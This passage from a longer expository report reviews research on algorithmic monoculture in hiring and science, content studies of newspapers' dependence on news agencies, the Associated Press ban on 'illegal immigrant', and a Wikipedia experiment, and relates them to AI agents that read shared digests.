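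Sharing a model had less predictable effects. One task was to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the prediction, models trained only on these photographs failed the same people more often than models all built on CLIP, a large image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models without CLIP learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid.

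In the language experiments, failures overlapped most when the shared model stayed fixed and only a final layer was trained for each task. Adjusting 0.08% of the shared model's parameters reduced the overlap about as much as adjusting all of them. The amount of shared material therefore does not reliably predict how many failures systems will share, and its breadth may matter more. These experiments varied how the models were built but did not vary what they read before answering.

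### Why a fixed number of jobs limits exclusion

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan had helped start the debate by co-writing the 2021 model.

The most prominent objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a person it rates badly may be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all, because the pool shrinks as firms hire. The runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

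If each firm instead hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under polyculture, but only because this assumes that polyculture creates more jobs.

Monoculture could still change who those ten people are. Whether it puts a minority of ten at greater risk depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm puts some group last, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not, since 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan point out that under polyculture a candidate can miss out even if all 90 firms rank them second, because each firm may hire its own favorite.

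They also doubt that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B without a job, and the same happens if both rankings reverse the next year. Under monoculture, the firms would share one ranking, so a reversal would leave a different candidate without a job.

### How much firms can lose when they choose freely

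Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that polyculture makes better use of information. They first reply that the models exaggerate this advantage by assuming that independent evaluators make independent errors. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. Different algorithms often learn from overlapping data and read the same résumés. The realistic alternative to a shared ranking is therefore a set of partly correlated rankings, which may be worth only a few independent opinions by the effective-number formula.

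Their second reply is that firms can look elsewhere if a shared ranking serves them badly. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the resulting loss. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) Their model allows any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. At equilibrium, when no firm could gain by switching, the total value of the hires is at least half that of the best possible arrangement.

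The proof compares the candidates hired in equilibrium with those hired under the best arrangement. If earlier firms in the equilibrium have already taken candidates who make up at least half the value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium has at least half that value. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the relevant firms choose, and each firm could expect to get its part by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

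The limit of two can't be improved, as an example shows. Many firms are hiring from a pool of two good candidates of almost equal value and a large number of worthless ones. One shared ranking always puts the better candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top, in random positions. If every firm uses the first ranking, they hire the better candidate and almost certainly miss the other good one. Yet no firm switches, because its chance of choosing first and getting the better candidate is worth slightly more than switching.

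Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest and say the loss is usually well below the limit, but that limit is a factor of two, so firms can still lose half of what they could have had. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for employees who cost more than they produce, and in that case monoculture can turn a positive total value into a negative one.

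Biased rankings weaken the guarantee. If the right order is only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

When the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, δ is 0.5 and the limit is 5. If rankings can be arbitrarily bad, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a shared source is systematically biased, which is one of the critics' main concerns.

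It also relies on decision-makers changing course when that benefits them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while human players diversified. The paper's own simulation of a freight market, where prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices, gives a more hopeful result. The language models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on market institutions.

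### Combining many judgments into one shared ranking

Hedden and Raghavan's third reply is that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. A single algorithm could combine the judgments that many separate evaluators would have made and give every firm the result. They call this an ensemble.

They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate with noise of the same size. In the ensemble, every firm saw the average of all those estimates. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each, and in another, firms with ten jobs each hired at the same time.

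Across 1,000 runs of each version, firms hired the best people under the ensemble, with polyculture a close second and ordinary monoculture further behind. Averaging the 25 firms' estimates reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. Under polyculture, the same 25 estimates are available, but each firm uses only one to hire.

An ensemble may also be harder to manipulate, because a candidate who learns to trick one component can raise the average score only a little, while real improvement raises every component's score.

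The simulation assumes that the separate estimates already exist and have independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan admit that gathering them could be impractical, since every manager in a hiring ensemble would have to assess every candidate. Correlated errors would reduce the gain.

### Too little exploration

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling is about learning over time. If everyone follows the same recommendations, people may never try the options that the system wrongly rates as poor, and so never discover the mistake.

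Their model has two options, such as two restaurants, each with an unknown chance of pleasing a customer. Customers arrive one at a time and choose the option with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, customers stop going and its record never recovers. Under monoculture, all customers see the same record. Under polyculture, they are split into groups that start with the same small sample but then see only their own group's results.

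Suppose that, given the initial sample, a group has probability p of settling permanently on the worse option. The probability that k separate groups all do so is pᵏ. If p is 10%, three groups all make the mistake 0.1% of the time. When the groups settle on different options, someone who sees all the records has plenty of evidence about both and can tell which is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to miss the better option.

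The theorem measures what an observer who can see all the records could learn. Groups that settled on the worse option keep choosing it unless someone tells them it is worse, so separate groups help only if somebody eventually compares their results.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. Google, Netflix and other large platforms deliberately show some results they expect to be worse, to learn how users respond. Customers who have unusual tastes or ignore the recommendations also produce information for everyone else. In hiring, most firms have to try someone other than the top candidate, because they can't all hire the same person.

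In their simulation of repeated hiring, which had 100 candidates and 200 rounds, polyculture still made better hires than ordinary monoculture under scarcity and learned more about who the best candidates were. An ensemble that began with all the firms' initial information made better hires than either and learned as much as polyculture did.

### Researchers who copy the most successful method

Exploration is important in science because researchers may abandon a good method too early when a colleague's currently works better. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 researchers working on the same problem. A solution consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions about method. The value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that helps one project can harm another. An AI system can advise on ten decisions, such as how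 to analyze data, but not on the other ten, such as how to run a study with patients.

In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful neighbor, try changing one decision within their own expertise, or consult the AI. The basic AI recommends the ten technical decisions of the researcher currently doing best in the community. Researchers accept the advice only if it improves their results.

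This advice reduced the diversity of methods by 25% on average. Whether the reduction did harm depended on how separable the technical decisions were from the rest. When at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within one half of the problem, light or moderate use of the AI led to better final results than no AI. When 70% or fewer of the dependencies did, the AI made little difference to the results at best, and heavy use made them worse.

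The AI helped researchers early on, whatever their level of expertise. Researchers with expertise in only five decisions kept a small benefit at the end. Those with expertise in 15 often finished worse off than they would have without AI, because they gave up explorations of their own that would have led to something better.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two changes to the AI. In one, it recommended the technical decisions of a randomly chosen researcher from the top 10%. This helped only on separable problems, since varied advice can still be wrong for the researcher who receives it. In the other, the AI recommended the single change that would most improve the researcher's own combination of decisions. This personalized advice improved results on a much wider range of problems and, with light use, preserved or slightly increased diversity.

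The model's assumptions favor personalized advice. The AI knows each researcher's exact situation and the true value of every change it considers, although a version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. Researchers also recognize bad advice at once, so they lose only one round to it. The simulated researchers have no beliefs, so the model can't show whether personalized advice would reinforce people's existing biases.

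A digest that gives every agent the same account of best practice resembles the basic AI. Search extracts tailored to a query are closer to personalized advice, but a short query contains much less information about the user's situation than the simulated AI has.

### From hiring to reading

The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model occurs because only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of agents can use the same fact. If both firms in the example could hire the same person, each would get 7.39 by using the vendor's ranking and 7.14 by using its own recruiters. So the 2021 result gives agents that answer separate users' questions no reason to avoid the most accurate digest. It could still apply to agents that compete for something scarce, such as trading agents looking for an underpriced stock. The loss in the jury models, however, doesn't depend on scarcity.

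The abundance of facts also weakens the defense of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the objection about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. Film awards have no such limit, since every jury could honor the same actor, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that strict monoculture would probably exclude more people there. The same is true of sources, since every agent can read the same page. If all agents read the top ten results of one ranking, none of them reads the eleventh page, which might reach the top ten of another ranking if there were several. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to make award shows differ, because viewers would notice if they were all the same, but someone who consults a single agent can't make that comparison.

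The exploration objection is also stronger for reading than for hiring, because nothing forces any agent to look further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan's model of the objection, in which monoculture means shared information rather than a shared algorithm, fits digests particularly well for that reason.

The strongest argument for shared digests is that they can be ensembles. Agents that all read an encyclopedia article drawing on 30 sources may have better evidence, and so may do better, than agents that each find one source. But the simulated ensemble uses every estimate and ranks all 1,000 candidates, whereas a digest has to leave out most of its source material. Averaging also suits a question with one right answer better than a dispute about values, where a reader may need to see the views separately.

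In the hiring models, firms know who the candidates are, and in the exploration model, customers know that the other restaurant exists. An agent that reads only a digest may not know that an omitted source or view exists. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss a similar problem in science, the "illusion of exploratory breadth" (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), in which researchers believe they are considering all the possibilities when their tools have already narrowed them. The limit of two on the welfare loss assumes that firms switch whenever another ranking would serve them better. An agent can't make that choice if it has no sign that anything is missing, as when a DeepWiki guide omits a folder without any notice.

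## Content studies of newspapers that rely on news agencies

In models of copying and monoculture, the harm from a shared source depends on how often people copy it and whether they all take the same things from it. Researchers have measured both for newspapers, usually through content studies, which compare what a news agency sent out with what its customers published.

### One report, many subscribers

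According to *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018), newspapers set up the first news agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to get wider foreign coverage at a lower cost. Agencies now cover everything from politics to sports. An agency journalist might report on a court hearing or condense a press release, and the agency sends the same text to all its subscribers, who pay a fee and may print it word for word. At each newspaper, an editor decides whether to use the text, how much to cut and what headline to give it.

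A news agency selects stories before any local editor does. If it doesn't cover a hearing, its subscribers will probably miss the hearing too, unless one of them has a reporter there.

Agencies may also rely on subscribers to assemble a balanced account. In *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025), the editor-in-chief of LETA, Latvia's only national news agency, says that LETA doesn't ask all sides for their opinion on an issue. It publishes items one by one and expects each outlet to combine them. A website that runs a single item may therefore give its readers only one side.

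### How the choice of subjects affects readers

An agency's choice of subjects could influence which subjects readers think are important, even if every report is accurate. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw called this influence agenda-setting in their classic 1972 study. It is distinct from influence over what people think about those subjects. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the voters' ranking with how much attention the news media serving the town gave each issue. The correlation was about 0.97.

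The Chapel Hill result can't show whether voters followed the news or editors covered what voters already cared about. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* points out that the result came from a single comparison in one community and used the voters' combined priorities. The result therefore doesn't show that any individual voter's priorities matched the news.

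Later research mostly supports the idea, though with weaker correlations. McCombs reports correlations of 0.5 or more in the vast majority of comparisons. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, call the evidence mixed but supportive on the whole, especially for subjects that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. In one of their examples, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994. Public concern followed newspaper crime coverage, with a correlation of 0.70. The coverage is a plausible cause, since the crime rate was falling at the time.

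News organizations also influence one another, which researchers call intermedia agenda-setting. In an interview published by the University of Colorado, McCombs said that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* influence other media because they can send dozens of reporters to cover a story. A news agency can likewise send more reporters than a small newspaper can, and the newspaper can also print the agency's text.

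### What editors did with the wire

For a week in February 1949, an editor at a Midwestern morning paper kept every agency dispatch that reached his desk. He chose the national and international news for about 30,000 households. After finishing his pages at one in the morning, he wrote on each rejected dispatch why he hadn't used it, which took up to two hours a night. White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964, first published in 1950) calls him "Mr. Gates".

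Mr. Gates received copy from three agencies and printed about a tenth of it. Of the 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories in White's table, 640 were a lack of space. Others were personal, such as "He's too Red" or "don't care for suicide stories". White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective.

McCombs and Shaw later drew a different conclusion from the same data. They ranked seven kinds of news, such as crime, labor and politics, by how much the agencies sent and by how much Mr. Gates used. *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two rankings. When another researcher repeated the study with the same editor 17 years later, the correlation was 0.80. Mr. Gates's tastes affected which political stories he ran, but the agencies' supply seems to have influenced how much politics he ran overall. Gieber (1956) studied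 editors at 16 Wisconsin dailies and, by White's account, was troubled to find that they did not really examine the incoming news critically.

Agency and newspaper editors might simply agree on what makes a good mix of news. To test this, Whitney and Becker gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two files, each containing the openings of 98 news stories, and asked them to choose 21 from each. One file contained equal numbers of seven kinds of story, and the other had roughly the mix that Mr. Gates used to receive.

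| Kind of story | Share of choices from the even file | Share of the uneven file | Share of choices from the uneven file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| International | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

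The editors' choices from the two files were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. If the editors had had a fixed idea of the right mix, they would have made similar choices from both. Choices from the uneven file largely followed its contents, with a correlation of 0.71. The main exception was international news, which made up a much smaller share of the editors' choices than of the file.

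Whitney and Becker took this as support for the view that editors accept the agencies' mix "uncritically". But an editor who judged each story on its merits, without thinking about the mix, would also tend to reproduce the file's proportions, because a file with more political stories has more good political stories. The experiment shows that supply affects the mix, but not that editors deliberately follow the agency's mix.

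The editors agreed much less about individual stories. Only 7 of 98 stories in the even file, and 24 in the uneven one, were chosen by at least half of the editors. Whitney and Becker also cite a 1959 study of six small Michigan dailies, in which only eight of 764 agency stories appeared in all six papers. By contrast, 24 Iowa dailies that relied on one Associated Press feed gave each kind of news very similar emphasis to what it had in the feed, with an agreement score of 0.915 out of 1. Newspapers that share a source can therefore have much the same mix of subjects without running the same stories.

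### Tracing agency text by computer

Counting the articles that credit a news agency is an unreliable way to measure how much newspapers depend on agencies. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of five British newspapers in which 1% of articles named an agency as a source, although the study's researchers traced more than half of the news to agencies.

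Newer studies compare the texts themselves. Software turns each text into a list of words and gives more weight to rare words, because a person's name identifies an event better than a word like "government". It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of word i in the two texts. The similarity is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. If each text has four equally weighted words and the texts share three, the similarity is 0.75.

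Boumans and colleagues used this method on a year of Dutch news. They collected 119,452 items that the national agency ANP released in 2014, along with 247,161 articles from the print and online editions of three newspapers and from Nu.nl, a popular news site. They left out opinion pieces, regional news and lifestyle sections. They counted an article as agency-based if it had a similarity of at least 0.65 to an ANP item from the same day or the two days before. Manual checks showed that most of the content was identical at that level.

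By this test, 48.4% of the articles came mainly from ANP. The share averaged 68% for online news, with Nu.nl at 75%, and 23% for print. Among print editions, it was 48% for the free paper *Metro*, 16% for the quality paper *de Volkskrant* and 12% for the popular *De Telegraaf*. These figures may be underestimates, because the high threshold excludes articles that used only a little agency material.

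Boumans and colleagues also measured how much journalists changed the text. They counted the smallest number of character edits, L, that would turn the agency's text into the article. They then subtracted the difference in length, so that cutting a report didn't count as rewriting it:

index = 1 − [L − (A − B)] / B

A is the length of the agency text and B the length of the article. If an editor cuts a 3,000-character report to 1,000 characters and changes nothing else, the index is 1. If the editor also replaces 200 of the remaining characters, it is 0.8. Agency-based articles averaged 0.87 online, which typically meant a shortened text with at most one or two words changed. The print average was 0.74. Nu.nl used the most agency material but rewrote it more than most of the others, with an index of 0.72.

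Readers could often see where the news came from. Nu.nl credited ANP in 96% of its agency-based articles and the website of *de Volkskrant* did so in 95%, but *De Telegraaf* never credited the agency.

### When dependence produces the same news

Newspapers can depend heavily on one agency and still differ from each other. Suppose an agency sends out 300 items a day. Two newspapers that each print 30 could choose entirely different ones, but two websites that each publish 240 must have at least 180 in common.

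Welbers and colleagues measured the overlap between news agency and newspaper articles in Dutch political news. They selected 59,687 articles from 1996, 2008 and 2013 and compared the nouns and names in the headlines and first five sentences. Manual checks suggested that a similarity score of 0.4 meant two texts covered the same event, and that 0.7 meant one was at least a partial copy of the other.

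In print, about 31% of political articles covered an event that ANP had reported first, but only about 9% were copies. Dependence rose between 1996 and 2008 and then leveled off or fell, although newspapers were still under financial pressure. ANP was also cutting staff, and newspapers may have found other sources on the internet.

Websites depended on ANP much more. Between 50% and 75% of online political articles at the four newspapers that subscribed to it in 2013 were full or partial copies of its reports. Half of the online articles that matched an ANP report appeared within 14 minutes of it. At that speed, an error could reach several websites before the agency corrected it.

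The print papers mostly chose different ANP items. For most pairs, fewer than 30% of one paper's agency-based articles came from items that the other had also used, and the highest figure was 42%. Among the websites of *Algemeen Dagblad*, *de Volkskrant* and *Trouw*, the overlap was above 90%. The three newspapers shared an owner, which had set up a central editorial board for their online news in 2011. The shared agency can't explain all of the overlap, since a single board also made many of the choices.

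In Latvia, Šķestere compared 1,434 items from the news agency LETA with 1,318 articles on leading news websites. LETA's text was the starting point for 47% of the articles, and 37% of them reproduced it almost word for word. The figures varied widely between sites. On Apollo.lv, 75% of articles started from LETA's text, while the public broadcaster's site relied on the agency least.

The Latvian total is almost the same as the Dutch 48.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Šķestere used a lower similarity threshold of 0.5 and studied coverage of only one subject, a reform that reduced the number of local authorities. Much of that story came from official announcements, so outlets may have relied on the agency more than usual.

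International news may come from even fewer sources. Paterson (2007), in *International news on the internet*, compared major news sites with the output of news wholesalers between 2001 and 2006 and concluded that most online users were getting their international news from two agencies. The data are two decades old, but they show that having many websites doesn't guarantee many original reports.

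### Have newspapers grown more alike?

If greater dependence on agencies made newspapers more alike, their content should have converged over time. Beckers, Masini and colleagues (2017), in *Are newspapers' news stories becoming more alike?*, looked for this convergence in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They grouped articles from nine newspapers by the story they covered, using one week from each of 1983, 1993, 2003 and 2013. For each year, they calculated how strongly the choice of stories correlated between each pair of newspapers.

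The papers were most alike in 1983, before the web, when the average correlation was 0.092. It was 0.062 in both 1993 and 2003, and 0.078 in 2013. Beckers and colleagues speculate that newsrooms in 1983 had fewer ways to find out what was happening and depended more on sources such as agencies. The correlations are low partly because the method leaves out stories that no paper covered.

Ownership had a larger effect than the passage of time. Having the same owner raised the correlation between two papers by 0.122, and having the same profile, elite or popular, raised it by 0.088. There are also signs that relying on news agencies makes papers more alike. *Metro*, a free Belgian paper written mainly from agency reports, had an average correlation of 0.11 with the others in 2013, above the overall average for that year.

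With only one week sampled per year, an unusual week could distort the trend. The number of distinct stories fell from 2,497 in the 1983 week to 1,217 in the 2013 week. Newspapers can therefore differ from one another as much as before while together covering far fewer stories.

*Is the Internet Homogenizing or Diversifying the News?* (Powers and Benson, 2014) compared the print front pages and website home pages of three leading newspapers in each of three countries, the United States, Denmark and France. It found no clear trend toward sameness online. The study measured how much two newspapers differed in their choice of topics by adding up the differences between the shares each gave to politics, sports and so on, which produces a score from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.29 in print and 0.50 online for the American papers, 0.30 and 0.38 for the French, and 0.62 and 0.48 for the Danish.

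Powers and Benson suggest that American newspapers, which used to serve separate cities, had to distinguish themselves once they competed online for the same national audience. *The Washington Post* emphasized government, *The New York Times* emphasized business, and the *Los Angeles Times* emphasized entertainment.

All three countries' papers nevertheless credited a larger share of their material to agencies online than in print. The share was 4.2% in print and 5.7% online in the United States, 9.5% and 15.2% in France, and 5.0% and 21.3% in Denmark. Powers and Benson's results are compatible with the Dutch findings because they compared the mix of topics, authors and formats rather than the stories themselves. Two websites can give different amounts of space to sports and still publish the same agency report of a match. The study covered only three days in 2008 and relied on credits to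 identify agency material, which is often uncredited.

### More outlets but fewer topics

Studies of newspapers don't show what each reader sees. *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025), by the United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, examined the web browsing of about 8,500 people in the country over one month in 2021. Ofcom used software to group nearly 58,000 headlines from 23 outlets into topics. It measured the variety of topics each person saw using Shannon entropy, which is also the basis of Wright and colleagues' effective number of claims.

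People who relied more on search engines, social media and news aggregators saw news from more outlets but on fewer topics. For example, someone might read about the same football transfer on ten websites. People who got more of their online news from public service broadcasters such as the BBC saw a wider range of topics.

The result shows that counting outlets can give a misleading picture of diversity, but it doesn't show that intermediaries narrow anyone's reading. People with narrow interests may use them more. Ofcom cites a German study by Jürgens and Stark that supports this explanation. Heavy users of search engines and some social media saw less diverse news than light users, but an individual's news became more diverse when they started using intermediaries more.

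Ofcom also didn't trace agency text, so the study can't show whether shared reports contributed to the pattern. Ofcom couldn't see what people read in apps or social media feeds, and could link only about 13% of news sessions to an intermediary.

### What newspapers would have printed otherwise

A close match in wording is good evidence that a newspaper used an agency's text, but it does not show what the newspaper would have printed without the agency. It might have sent its own reporter, rewritten a rival's article, used a press release or run nothing on the subject. If the agency's text replaced an independent report, it reduced diversity, but if the newspaper would otherwise have run nothing, it increased the newspaper's coverage.

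The Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* provides a partial test of ANP's influence, because it ended its contract with the agency in 2010. By 2013, far fewer of its political articles closely matched ANP's text, but many still covered events that ANP had reported first. Welbers and colleagues suggest that ANP may have been faster to report events *NRC* would have covered anyway, or that *NRC* may have picked up ANP's news from other papers and websites. The first explanation would mean that counting shared events exaggerates ANP's influence, while the second would mean that ANP still influenced *NRC* indirectly after the contract ended.

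A newspaper article and an agency report can also be similar because both draw on the same press release. Boumans and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because another Dutch study found only three copied press releases among 19,985 newspaper articles about organizations. In Latvia, Šķestere found that about a quarter of LETA's items on the reform closely resembled press releases, though word-for-word copying was rare. Some of what Latvian websites took from LETA may therefore have originally come from a ministry or another organization.

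Researchers could get better evidence by tracking how subscribers' articles change after a news agency changes its own output, as the Associated Press did when it banned the term "illegal immigrant".

Independent reporting was never a realistic alternative for many small papers. Most of the roughly 1,780 American dailies that White counted were in smaller cities and relied on a single agency feed. They could hardly have sent a reporter to every Senate hearing. Some websites still face the same limits. The editor of Tvnet.lv told Šķestere that commercial media would find it very hard to work without an agency. Even the public broadcaster's website sometimes uses LETA when its own staff are away. Boumans and colleagues expect that if ANP collapsed, large Dutch news organizations could replace its services themselves, but small ones would suffer badly.

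Sharing routine news can also free journalists to specialize. Beckers and colleagues describe a Belgian publisher whose popular paper supplied sports news to its sister papers, while another covered culture and a third finance. Each paper could offer better coverage of more subjects, though the three became more alike.

### How editors differ from AI agents

Mr. Gates could compare three agencies' accounts of the same event and knew what he had rejected, whereas an agent that reads a digest sees only what someone else selected. Editors who received the same agency stories also chose differently among them, because they had different tastes and readers. Agents that run on the same model may vary much less, and in that respect may be more like the Dutch websites that copied ANP within minutes than like the print papers.

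However, an agent usually looks something up because a user has asked about it, so a digest has less influence than a newspaper over which subjects come up. It may have more influence over which aspects of a subject the user hears about.

Weaver and colleagues call the equivalent effect in news "second-level agenda-setting". In one of their examples, researchers compared which traits Spanish newspapers and voters emphasized when describing the three main candidates for prime minister in 1996, and whether the descriptions were positive, negative or neutral. The median correlation with voters' descriptions was 0.70 for two local newspapers and 0.81 for two national ones. As in Chapel Hill, the correlation doesn't prove that voters took their views from the newspapers. But if people do learn about candidates this way, a digest that omits a candidate's record could affect what users learn, even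 when they choose whom to ask about.

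## Experiments in which a shared human-edited source was changed

Content studies can show that a newspaper copied a news agency, but not what the newspaper would have printed otherwise. Experiments come closer because, when a shared source changes for only some readers or subjects, the others show roughly what would have happened without the change. Researchers have made such comparisons using a phrase that a news agency banned, two made-up days of news, and Wikipedia articles that they published or withheld at random.

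### A news agency bans a phrase

In April 2013, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies many American newspapers and broadcasters, banned the term "illegal immigrant", which its guidelines had previously recommended. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) used this sudden change to test whether an agency's wording reaches other outlets and affects what their audiences think.

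According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), the term almost vanished from AP dispatches after the ban, while the amount, tone and political slant of immigration coverage stayed the same. AP allowed substitutes such as "living in the country illegally", but its journalists mostly stopped mentioning legal status. The ban therefore removed information as well as a loaded phrase, and either change could have affected readers.

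Djourelova looked for copied text to find out which outlets relied on AP. Her *Online Appendix* (2023) describes software that compared the opening of each article containing the word "immigrant" with AP dispatches from the previous day. An article counted as copied if more than half of its text matched a dispatch. Even among articles that matched almost completely, no more than 60% credited AP. The software ignored dispatches from the same day because AP also redistributes its members' stories, so AP might have copied the outlet.

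A before-and-after comparison would overstate AP's effect. At daily newspapers, the average share of articles about immigrants that used the banned term fell from 30.3% to 16.1%. But by Djourelova's measure, only about 4% of these newspapers' articles about immigrants came from AP. Even if all of those had used the term before the ban and none did afterward, they would explain only about 4 of the 14 percentage points. The rest of the fall must come from copying that the software missed or from changes in the newspapers' own writing, which may have had nothing to do with AP.

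Djourelova therefore compared the change at outlets that relied on AP with the change at outlets that didn't. Suppose the term's share falls from 30% to 12% at a newspaper that copies AP, and from 30% to 20% at one that never does. The estimated effect of the ban is the extra 8-point fall at the first newspaper, assuming both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Djourelova's 2020 working paper, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, reported that articles using the term fell by 28% in AP-reliant outlets relative to others. The abstract of the published version gives no percentage but calls the spread of the ban "sizable".

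The decline was larger at left-leaning outlets, so editors differed in how much of AP's change they passed on to readers. This could have made newspapers less alike. Suppose right-leaning papers used the term in 40% of their articles about immigrants before the ban and 35% after it, while left-leaning papers went from 20% to 5%. Average use would have fallen from 30% to 20%, but the gap between the two groups would have grown from 20 points to 30.

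### From newspapers to readers and their friends

Djourelova then used a large election survey to compare counties by how heavily their newspapers relied on AP. After the ban, support for increasing border security fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of reliance on AP (roughly the typical distance between a county and the average). That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on the question. Support also fell for letting police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally, fining companies that employ them, and denying them public services.

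Views on health care and gay marriage showed no similar effect, which suggests that AP-reliant counties weren't simply becoming more liberal at the time. Djourelova also repeated the comparison with Reuters, a rival agency that didn't adjust its immigration language until 2014, and then less abruptly. Reliance on Reuters had no such effect, so a general trend among readers of agency news is an unlikely explanation. These checks can't rule out some other influence on immigration views that reached AP-reliant counties at the same time.

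The shift occurred mainly among people who called themselves moderates and had little exposure to immigrants. In the working paper, frequent readers accounted for the shift. Both patterns fit the idea that the news persuaded people who had weaker prior opinions and saw the new wording often.

Opinions may have spread further through friends. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (*Economic Inquiry*, 2026) compared areas by the strength of their Facebook ties to the places the ban affected most. Attitudes to immigration became less hostile in areas with stronger ties, and the effect was larger among people who used social media for political information. It probably came through the changed attitudes of people in the connected counties.

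If so, Djourelova's comparison probably understates the ban's total effect, because opinion was also shifting in some of the counties with little exposure to AP. But both studies assume that opinion in AP-reliant counties would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### Changing the mix of stories

AP's ban changed the wording of the news but not its subjects. In an experiment with 46 Ohio editors, Whitney and Becker changed the mix of subjects instead. When a file contained stories in the agencies' usual proportions, the editors' choices largely followed that mix.

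When the other file in Whitney and Becker's experiment had equal numbers of each kind of story, the editors chose international news least often, although it is the most common kind in the usual mix. Their choices matched neither the equal proportions nor the usual ones. Across the seven kinds of story, the correlation between the usual mix and the editors' choices from the equal file was −0.41, though with so few categories this is not reliably different from zero. Editors may treat familiar proportions as a guide to what they should run, and fall back on their own preferences when the proportions look wrong.

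Differences in quality between the files are unlikely to explain the result. Five Ohio State University journalism staff with editing experience rated every story for newsworthiness, and the researchers used the ratings to balance each category across the two files. About half the editors began with each file, and the order made no detectable difference.

Newspaper and television editors also differed more in their choices with the equal file than with the usual mix. With the equal file, newspaper editors picked more crime, accidents, human interest and international news, while television editors picked more politics, labor and national news. With the usual mix, the two groups made nearly identical choices, except that newspaper editors still preferred human interest stories and television editors national ones.

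Editors also agreed more on individual stories with the usual mix, where more than three times as many stories were chosen by at least half of them as with the equal mix. The files contained different items, so a few especially strong stories might explain part of this difference. Still, the result suggests that the make-up of a shared source can affect how much its users differ.

### New chemistry articles on Wikipedia

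Experts also respond to popular summaries. During a strike at *The New York Times* in 1978, its science journalists kept writing about research from a leading medical journal, but the newspaper didn't publish their work. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of coverage from the journalists' skill at choosing important papers. Thompson and Hanley (2017) report in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* that published coverage raised a paper's first-year citations by about 73%, and they tested whether an encyclopedia has a similar influence.

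Researchers paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded about half, chosen at random, and held back the rest. The uploaded articles, or the pages into which Wikipedia's editors merged them, each received more than 4,400 views a month.

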